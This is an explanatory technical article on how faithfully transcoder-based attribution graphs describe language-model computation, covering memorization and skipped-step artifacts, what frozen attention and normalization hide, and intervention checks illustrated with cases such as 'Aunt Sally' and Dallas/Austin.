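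Olah then repeated one list in the training data. The list had ones in the first three places and zeros everywhere else. At 5% repetition, the transcoder learned a feature that fires on this list and outputs all three ones together. The features for the three separate numbers shifted so they no longer fired on it. The original function doesn't treat this list specially, so the memorization came entirely from the transcoder.

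The sparsity penalty favors memorization because the original function needs three active neurons for this list, whereas memorization needs only one active feature. Olah found that memorization required both repetition and pressure toward sparsity, and that its strength depended on the product of the two.

Suppose a simplified version of the feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places if it is positive. For a list that starts 1, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 1, so the error is zero. If the first number falls to 0.8, the correct output starts 0.8, 1, 1, but the feature writes 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. An attribution graph for the list that starts 1, 1, 1 would wrongly indicate that the second output depends on the first input.

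Olah reduced the problem by adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. The memorizing feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and we can't infer from one example how often this happens in language models. But the example does show that when a feature represents a specific passage, we can't tell from the feature alone whether the language model or the transcoder memorized the passage. Language models do memorize some passages, and in those cases the feature is accurate.

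### A CLT that skipped a step

A CLT has an additional way to go wrong because its features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of two statements is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the mechanism. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. They then trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs.

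Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly. The PLTs kept the two steps, but with enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, like a lookup table.

We can expose the difference by intervening between the two layers. Suppose both XORs are true, and we erase the result of $a \text{ XOR } b$ before the second layer reads it. The original model's answer changes from true to false, but the CLT's stays true because its features read the four inputs before the erasure. The error was zero on every input the model can receive, but none of those inputs produces the residual stream that the erasure creates.

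The usual sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. One decoder vector of length 1 gives a total length of 1, and two give $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Writing to a second layer therefore adds only 0.41 to the length, while a new feature with its own decoder of length 1 would add 1. If the feature is already strongly active, the tanh function in the penalty makes the increase from the extra decoder even smaller.

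The same paper offers preliminary evidence from real language models, in which CLTs and PLTs sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behavior. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes a line of the MIT software license with "sell". In the PLT graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features for words about selling. In the CLT graph, most of the influence comes directly from features in the first two layers, which looks like plain memorization. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, so the CLT may be right here and the PLTs may have added steps that don't exist.

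The two capital-city graphs from Ameisen and colleagues differ in a similar way. In the PLT graph, the "Copenhagen" features also activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this exchange, so the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful if the exchange occurs in the original model.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds a more systematic but still preliminary observation from two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the worry about shortcuts, but a feature that correctly combines the work of neurons in several layers might also resemble none of them individually.

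### What matching every layer rules out

A good reply to these examples is that a CLT or a set of PLTs has to reproduce the output of every MLP, so it can't reach the right answer through arbitrary intermediate states. It also has to do this across a huge variety of text. Ameisen and colleagues hope that these two requirements limit how far its mechanisms can diverge from the model's, but they say this isn't guaranteed.

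Olah compares the first requirement to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but if we force two of them to have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Bubble sort swaps out-of-order neighbors. Selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number into the next place. Starting from 3, 1, 2, both go to 1, 3, 2 and then to 1, 2, 3, so this list can't distinguish them. Starting from 3, 2, 1, bubble sort goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before it reaches 1, 2, 3, while selection sort gets there in one swap. We therefore need to compare the steps on many lists, just as a transcoder needs to match the MLPs on many texts.

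This argument rules out the toy model's constant features, which would fail as soon as training included a second input. If the errors are small on nearly all ordinary text, they are usually small at both $x$ and $x'$ when we change one ordinary prompt into another. The single-MLP identity then guarantees a small gap between the features' response to the change and the original MLP's response. Layer-by-layer matching also means that the features' combined output at each layer is close to the original MLP's output there.

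But training minimizes average error, which can be small even when some errors are large. The average is 1% if 99% of inputs have no error and the remaining 1% have errors as large as the output itself. Those inputs might be the strange prompts that someone wants to investigate. The argument also doesn't cover residual streams that arise only when a researcher changes a feature by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do to test their graphs.

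Matching a layer's output also doesn't determine how the layer computed it. Olah's transcoder imitated a single layer, so there was no intermediate state left to match, and it still memorized the repeated list. The same may happen with arithmetic in a real model. Lindsey and colleagues' transcoders break addition into something like a lookup table, with separate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with a few simple transformations. Lindsey and colleagues consider the lookup-table account accurate in a sense but think it misses important structure.

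The sorting comparison is also weaker for CLTs than for PLTs, because it depends on the substitute performing one step at a time and starting each from the correct state. PLTs work this way, but a CLT can produce the output of layer 20 with features that read at layer 2. In the Boolean example, the CLT matched both layers on every input and still skipped the second step.

### How much a good fit recovers in practice

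To measure how much a good fit narrows down the possible mechanisms, researchers need a language model whose correct units they already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built one with five layers and trained it on short children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time, so most neurons specialize in a recognizable concept. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, with the same number of units and the same sparsity, so it could in principle have copied that MLP exactly.

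The transcoder's error fell to 1%. Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron to the transcoder feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random vectors would average about 0.24, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The transcoder had therefore learned a good deal about the neurons but had not recovered most of them precisely.

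The average counts every neuron equally, including those that rarely fire and so hardly affect the error, so the transcoder may have recovered the most active neurons better than 0.709 suggests. The result also partly supports the reply about matching, because a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's outputs, without having to predict them from the inputs, reached only 0.465. The transcoder still scored higher when Korznikov and colleagues changed the sparsity settings. Having to imitate the computation brings the features closer to the real units, but a 1% error doesn't mean the features and the units are the same.

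Retraining also suggests that a good fit does not determine which features a transcoder learns. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared pairs of transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, identically except for their random starting values. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder vector. Of the million features in each transcoder, only about 22,000 recurred, and they accounted for about 14% of feature activations.

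Two different dictionaries can describe the same mechanism, since a computation can have more than one accurate description. But if a feature disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, its presence in a graph is weak evidence that the original model has a corresponding unit. About half of the recurring features in the largest transcoders closely matched a single MLP neuron. Across the layers of Gemma 3 4B, such features also accounted for almost all of the similarity between the transcoders' Jacobians and the MLPs'.

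## What frozen attention and normalization leave out

Some causes never appear in an attribution graph, not even as error nodes. The frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators are exactly right on the prompt, so they have no error nodes. But the graph doesn't show what produced them, and this gap doesn't lower the replacement score or the completeness score.

### What a head reads and what it copies

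Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position where an attention head writes, and $x_k$ the stream at a position it could read from. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head computes

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \text{output}_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The first two formulas are the QK (query-key) circuit, in which the softmax function turns the scores $s_{qk}$ into attention weights that add up to 1. The third is the OV (output-value) circuit.

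A feature at position $k$ can change both what the head copies and how much the head reads from that position. For a small change $dx_k$, the product rule separates the two effects:

$$d\,(A_{qk} W_{OV} x_k) = A_{qk} W_{OV}\, dx_k + dA_{qk}\, W_{OV} x_k$$

Freezing the attention weights sets $dA_{qk}$ to zero, so the graph includes only the first term. It therefore leaves out any effect a feature at position $q$ has on where the head attends, which is the only way that feature affects this output.

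Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has two attention layers and no MLPs. A transcoder has nothing to replace here, so the attribution graph has no error nodes. Every path leads back to a token, and both scores are 1. But all of the model's decisions are about where to attend, and the graph explains none of them.

### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small attention-only models can do this too, using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came after it.

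The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt, but not that it attended to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the last word of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that older methods could explain this match, so circuit tracing is arguably a step backwards here.

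An example with invented numbers shows how much the graph can leave out. Suppose a head can attend to "Sally" or to ten other tokens. The match on "Aunt" gives "Sally" an attention score of 5, and the other tokens score 0, so the head puts about 94% of its attention on "Sally". If copying "Sally" at full attention would add 10 to its logit, the graph shows an edge of 9.4 from "Sally". Without the match, all eleven tokens would have the same score, and the edge would be only 0.9. The match on "Aunt" therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the effect, but the graph has no edge for it.

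### The end of World War II

The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", along with a direct path from the letter itself.

This explains how the letter reached the output, but the hard part is knowing that 1945 is correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were important. They suspected that the features direct attention to the right option, but they couldn't check this in the graph because it doesn't include effects on attention.

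The circuit-tracing researchers chose most of their published case studies from prompts where attention was not central, and they report many other prompts where freezing attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Hanna and colleagues also warn that transcoder circuits often miss the features that matter for attention.

### What a fixed denominator hides

When one component of a vector grows, normalization leaves less room for the others. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If some feature doubles the first component, the vector becomes (6, 4) and its length rises to about 7.2:

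| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector, divided by 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| First component doubled, divided by its new length of 7.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| First component doubled, still divided by 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

In the original model, the second component shrinks by about 30% even though nothing changed it directly. With the frozen denominator, it stays the same, and the first component grows by 0.60 instead of 0.23.

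Models may use this effect to discard old information. Ameisen and colleagues observed that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in the 18-layer model, as other researchers had found in several open models. One proposed explanation is that a layer can shrink old information by writing new information at a larger size, which raises the normalization denominator. In an attribution graph, the edges from the old features would be small because the method divides them by this large denominator, but no edge would show that the new features made them small.

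Freezing the denominator also distorts the size of a change. In the table, the whole vector moves by 0.34 in the original model and by 0.60 with the denominator frozen. Larger perturbations make the discrepancy worse, because the original's normalized vector always has length 1, while the frozen version can grow without limit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the effects of perturbations in the local replacement model differ so much in size from the original's, even when their directions are similar. They froze attention in both models for that comparison, so changes in attention patterns can't be responsible. They haven't confirmed that normalization is the cause, and transcoder errors, which grow from layer to layer, may also contribute.

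Freezing the denominator can be the better choice for some questions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) deliberately freezes it when estimating how much each model component matters. Otherwise, removing a component lowers the denominator and enlarges the remaining components, which partly makes up for the loss and makes the removed component look less important than it was.

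*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a similar benefit in GPT-2 Small while looking for backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that usually do a job. Fixing the normalization denominators at their original values raised the accuracy of the search from 0.941 to 0.983, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Normalization had made the backup heads slightly harder to find, so they were not just a side effect of it.

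### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the original papers, introduced a way to include the QK circuit. It works because an attention score, before softmax, is a product of something at the query position and something at the key position. If we write each residual stream as a sum of features, we can multiply out the product.

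Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders for this. With activations $a_i$ and feature vectors $v_i$, the two streams are

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i^{q} v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a_j^{k} v_j + b + e_k$$

where $b$ is the autoencoder's bias and $e_q$ and $e_k$ are its errors at the two positions. The score is then

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q} a_j^{k}\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms that involve } b,\ e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

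Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, and researchers can list the pairs in order of size. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a heavily simplified list might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at the key position | Bias at the key position | Error at the key position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" at the query position | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
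| Bias at the query position | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Error at the query position | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The nine terms add up to a score of 6. The pair of matching features contributes 4, and the five terms that involve an error contribute a total of 0.5. A real list is much longer, since 100 active features at each position produce 10,000 pairs.

We also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's share of the edge, which they call its head loading. This is hard in a transcoder graph because an edge can skip many layers and pass through a different head in each. With 10 heads per layer, an edge that crosses six layers has 11 possible routes through each layer (one per head, plus one that bypasses them all), or about 1.8 million in total. Kamath and colleagues therefore put autoencoder features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer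 of attention.

### What the repair recovers

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps that the original graph had left out. First, a group of heads copies information from the first "Aunt" onto "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. In these heads, features for first names at the query position match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position. Second, at the later "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

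To test the second step, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only when computing the relevant heads' attention scores, leaving what the heads copied unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

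For the World War II question, a small group of heads carried the letter. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later described the main pair of features as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" at the query position and "correct answer" at the key position. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism.

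The method also revealed a mechanism that an ordinary attribution graph would miss even if its features were perfect. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and these input features don't explain why the answers differ. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" and signals that the statement is plausible when the color fits, while a different set attends to the same word and signals that something is wrong when it doesn't. An ordinary graph adds all the heads together, so it can't show this difference. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

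### What it costs and what stays unexplained

The repair gives up one of the main advantages of transcoders. Autoencoder features don't replace the MLP's computation, so their effects on each other through an MLP are no longer linear. An edge through an MLP may then apply only to the prompt being traced, or be impossible to interpret. Kamath and colleagues also tried two ways of keeping the transcoders and adding features for attention layers. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

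The version they chose still has errors. The terms with $e_q$ and $e_k$ are the part of the score that the features miss, and the bias terms are known exactly but don't correspond to a concept. In the World War II example, the "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. So we know how the model selected the correct option but not fully how it recognized it, though this gap is now visible in the graph.

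The method explains attention scores, but the model uses attention weights, and softmax makes each weight depend on every score. If a pair of features adds 4 to the score of every token, it doesn't affect the weights, even though it may be at the top of the list for "Sally". A reader therefore has to compare the list for "Sally" with the lists for other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues don't have an automatic way to do this.

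Individual heads may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders for attention layers in the 18-layer model. When they limited each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to get the same error, which suggests that attention behaviors are often spread over several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but had no confirmed example from a real language model.

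### Later ways to take attention apart

Several groups have since tried to explain attention without freezing it, or to replace it with more readable parts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace why each head attends where it does without training any substitute. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and token embeddings, and each head's QK matrix into separate directions. Then they remove the most important contributions one by one, recomputing the softmax each time to account for competition between tokens, until the head's attention to a token falls below a threshold.

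This decomposition avoids reconstruction errors because the pieces add up exactly to the original score. But each MLP in the graph is a single unit, so the graph doesn't explain what happens inside it. The pieces are also harder to interpret in larger models. In a statistical test of automatically written descriptions, 63% of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Transcoders replace MLPs, and other researchers have built a similar replacement for attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads, called Lorsa heads, only a few of which are active at a time. In April 2026, Neuronpedia began offering graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine these heads with transcoders (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing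 w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Each attention node comes with a list of the feature pairs that directed it. But Lorsa heads are trained approximations, so, like transcoders, they may not work the way the original layer does.

Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes simpler, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in GPT-2. The resulting graphs explain the retrained model, which may do some things differently from the original.

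None of these methods fully explains attention. Luger and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to break an attention layer into simple features as transcoders do for MLPs. They also show why an explanation from one prompt may be too narrow. They studied the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that, across a wide range of text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in dialogue and sentiment classification.

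### How to spot a prompt that depends on attention

A simple test is to state the graph's explanation in one sentence and substitute a wrong answer. For the World War II question, the explanation is that the model said "B" because "B" was one of the options. But "A" and "C" were options too, so the graph hasn't explained the choice. By contrast, the explanation that the model said "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't work for "Sacramento".

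Prompts are most likely to fail this test if the answer is already in the text, alongside other candidates of the same kind. Examples include multiple-choice questions, prompts with repeated names, and questions about a document or a table. In the graph, the typical sign is a strong edge directly from a word to features for saying that word. Another sign is a word that obviously matters to a human reader but has almost no influence, like "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

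Anyone who can run the model can then check by swapping 1945 and 1865 in the World War II question, which makes C the correct answer and keeps every token in a comparable position. If the model now answers "C", they can rerun the original question with the attention patterns from the swapped version. If this changes the answer from "B" to "C", the choice depends on attention, and a graph with frozen patterns can't explain it, whatever its replacement score.

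## Checks that can fail

Swapping 1945 and 1865 shows whether a graph has left out the choice that matters. The features and edges in the graph also need testing, and a test is informative only if unfaithful features might fail it. The exact output match is uninformative because even an empty dictionary passes. The checks below are more demanding and are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

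### Running the replacement model uncorrected

The simplest check is to run the replacement model without error terms and see whether it predicts the same next token as the original model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model did so on 50% of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts, which exclude cases where the original is highly confident of the next token. The share rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than PLTs.

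The confidence filter matters because a lot of text is easy to continue. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to make a base model imitate a reasoning model. Without them, the base model's top token already matched the reasoning model's about 61% of the time. A substitute has to beat a baseline like this before its matches mean much.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for the smallest Qwen-3 model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts come from the paper's own study of agent memory, so we can't compare this figure with the 50%. Any figure this high is also a reason to check that the program left out the error terms, since including them would make the match automatic.

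A failed match is also difficult to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can ruin the output. A graph's main path may therefore be right on a prompt where the replacement model picks the wrong token.

Replacing only some layers gives more detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replaced its late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced every MLP at every position. Partial replacement can also expose transcoders that have learned to cancel each other's errors. If the layer 4 transcoder cancels an error from the layer 3 transcoder, the two work well together, but the error gets through when the original layer 4 is put back. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* found no sign of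 this in its final transcoders, because the output always improved as more original layers were put back. Transcoders trained without one term of the loss still matched the internal activations well, but mixing them with original layers did much more damage.

These results all concern behavior, so a substitute that gets the right token by a different route passes as easily as a faithful one. The CLT that skipped a step in the Boolean example reproduced both layers on all 16 inputs, so it would score 100%. Ameisen and colleagues' filter also keeps only prompts that the original model gets right, so the matching token is always the correct one. A separately trained language model with a different design would presumably match on many of the same prompts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that matching outputs can rule out only mechanisms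 that would have behaved differently.

### How to perturb a feature in the original model

To test a mechanism, we have to interfere with it. If a graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model should make "Austin" less likely. The features belong to the transcoder, but the original model's neurons produce the response. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this makes the check partly independent of the substitute, since the effects a wrong substitute predicts would tend not to appear.

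To multiply a feature's activation $a_s$ by a factor $M$ in a PLT, we add $(M-1)\,a_s$ times its decoder vector to the true MLP output at the feature's layer. A factor of 0 removes (ablates) the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses the sign of its contribution.

A CLT feature is harder to edit because it writes to many layers. Suppose a layer 1 feature writes 1 unit to layer 2's output and 1 unit to layer 3's. In the original model, layer 3's neurons may produce that unit only in response to the unit from layer 2. If we add both units while the model runs normally, layer 3 still produces its own unit on top of the one we added, so the total is 3 units instead of 2.

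Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP in the range should output after the edit, and hold the outputs at those values so that the edit can't change them further. Layers after the range run normally and can respond to the edit.

A longer range includes more of the layers that the feature writes to, but it leaves fewer layers free to respond. For example, if we edit a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5, the edit may change a feature in layer 3. The effects of that change on layers 4 and 5 are then at least partly lost, because those layers' outputs are fixed.

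Iterative patching keeps these effects by recomputing the features inside the range as their inputs change. However, the transcoder then computes the responses in that range, so they are not independent evidence about the original model. Errors also accumulate each time the program converts activations into features and back. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option, so a reader should check which method produced a published result.

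### Why direct edges are almost certain to pass

Suppose we multiply feature $s$ by $M$ and patch every layer between it and a target feature $t$, with attention and normalization frozen. Nothing between the two features can respond, so the edit reaches $t$ only through fixed linear maps. The target's preactivation changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\, a_s\, w_{s \to t} = (M-1)\, A_{s \to t}$$

which is the edge weight from the graph times a number we chose. The experiment has recomputed the edge. In practice, the denominators can change or the range may stop short of the target, so the agreement isn't always perfect. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. The real test is whether the graph gets the knock-on effects right, meaning those that reach their target through other features.

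The two-layer toy model shows the difference. At input 2, its neurons output 2 and 3, and the final output is 7. For each of three dictionaries, we can remove the layer 1 feature and compare the local replacement model with the original:

| Dictionary | Layer 2 feature's activation, predicted | Measured | Final output, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct features | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
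| Sign-reversed features | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Features that ignore their input | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Every dictionary correctly predicts the change in the layer 2 feature, even the one whose features do the opposite of what the neurons do. Its sign-reversed layer 1 feature writes −2, so removing it raises the residual stream by 2, and the layer 2 feature's activation rises from 3 to 5. But the layer 2 feature subtracts its activation from the output, while the neuron it replaces adds it. The graph therefore predicts an output of 7, when the original's output is 11.

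The features that ignore their input also fail, despite their replacement score of 1. In their graph, layer 2 doesn't depend on layer 1, so we would expect the output to drop only to 5. But the layer 2 neuron does respond, and the output drops to 3.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports an intervention test that edges pass easily. The paper computes edges between autoencoder features from a first-order approximation, then tests the 40 strongest in each graph by pushing along the source feature's direction and measuring the target's preactivation. Across 36,000 interventions, one of its three measures of agreement averaged about 100% for every kind of autoencoder and was at least 95% on every graph. Since a first-order approximation describes the response to a small push, this result mostly confirms that the approximation holds for pushes of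 that size. The interventions don't test chains of several features.

Hanna and Ameisen isolated the knock-on effects in their Qwen-3 study. They took prompts on which a model had failed to say "an" when it should have, and multiplied the features for the planned word, such as "accountant", by 5. This made the correct article much more likely. When they repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, the effect was much weaker, and boosting the features did harm about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features. Freezing only the features for saying "a" or "an" would be an even sharper test, because it would show whether the effect takes the specific path in the graph.

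Constrained patching can also test which layer a knock-on effect takes place in. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect to grow as they extended the patched range, level off before layer 13, and then shrink as the range covered the layers that had to respond. If the graph had the intermediate features in the wrong layers, the measured curve would differ from this prediction.

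### How well influence predicts the effect of removing a feature

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whole graphs. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature in the graph, summed over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

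A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that strong connections in the graph tend to be strong in the model. But influence has no sign, so the researchers also ignored the sign of the measured effects. A graph that showed excitation wherever the model has inhibition could still score well. The comparison also includes features joined by direct edges, where agreement is nearly guaranteed, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone may be lower.

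Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model, let attention change in response, and measured the preactivations of the other 29. The average Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature in the image part of the model and 0.55 for the text part. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. For two other image generators, the medians were 0.64 and 0.57. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

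These results also allow a rough test of whether smaller error nodes mean better predictions, and here they did not. Error nodes supplied an average of 30% of the target feature's input (excluding the constant part) in the graphs for image features, but only 3.5% in the graphs for text features. Yet the text graphs ranked the effects less accurately, mostly because of weak and medium connections. Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the strongest connections, was nearly equal for the two groups, at 0.74 for text and 0.77 for images.

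Some predictions fail because removing one feature switches others on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. On five public pairs of such autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. An attribution graph that assumes the same features stay active can't predict those changes. On one pair for the small model Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting that nothing will change.

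Li then used the same edges to predict every feature's new score and selected the active features again. The median error fell to 0.121. Li also converted both sets of predictions into effects on the model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement, but there the more accurate feature predictions gave less accurate output predictions. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the output than actually occurred. A graph should therefore have to predict both the features and the output accurately, since accurate feature predictions don't guarantee accurate output predictions. Li tested autoencoders, not CLTs, but a CLT's features also jump when they cross their thresholds.

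### Perturbing both models

The most thorough of these checks is to make the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compare all the downstream effects. For a single MLP, the responses differ by the change in the transcoder's error, $e(x') - e(x)$, which one graph can't show. This check would reveal that the CLT in the Boolean example skipped a step.

Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model, with attention frozen in both models. They perturbed one token position at a time by changing an upstream feature, pushing along a feature's encoder vector, or pushing in a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get each model's response, then compared the two responses.

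One layer after the perturbation, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These numbers fit together. If the substitute's response is $r$ times as long as the original's and the cosine similarity is $c$, the squared error, as a share of the original's squared length, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.4. A typical pair of responses might then be equally long but point about 37 degrees apart. Predicting no response at all would give an error of 1.

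The agreement got much worse over the following layers. The directions diverged gradually, but the lengths could become very different, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the frozen normalization denominators. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on length, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. PLTs had cosine similarities close to the CLT's. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths, because errors have fewer chances to build up.

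These results look worse than those of the case studies, in which perturbations usually had the expected effects, partly because the case studies used an easier test. The researchers typically perturbed a whole group of similar features, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and used the layer range that gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues write that a graph would ideally let us predict the effect of perturbing any feature at any layer on any other feature. They found that predictions were reasonably good across a few layers and much worse over longer distances.

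This matters most for long paths. We can have more confidence in an edge between neighboring layers than in a chain of features that runs from layer 2 to layer 16. The figures are averages over many perturbations, though, so a particular chain may do much better or worse. To support a published path, researchers would need to run the comparison on that path's features.

### From Austin to Sacramento

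Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment in the open model Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They traced how the model answered when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they traced the same question about Oakland, they found a group of "California" features.

Next, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their original value. That value presumably came from the Oakland prompt, since the "California" features would hardly be active on the Dallas prompt. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range they chose because it was late enough for all the edited features to have an effect.

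| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | Below 0.036 | 0.112 |

The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Before the intervention, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento", and afterwards "Sacramento" was about 3.5 times as likely as "Austin". The difference between their logits therefore moved by at least 3.75.

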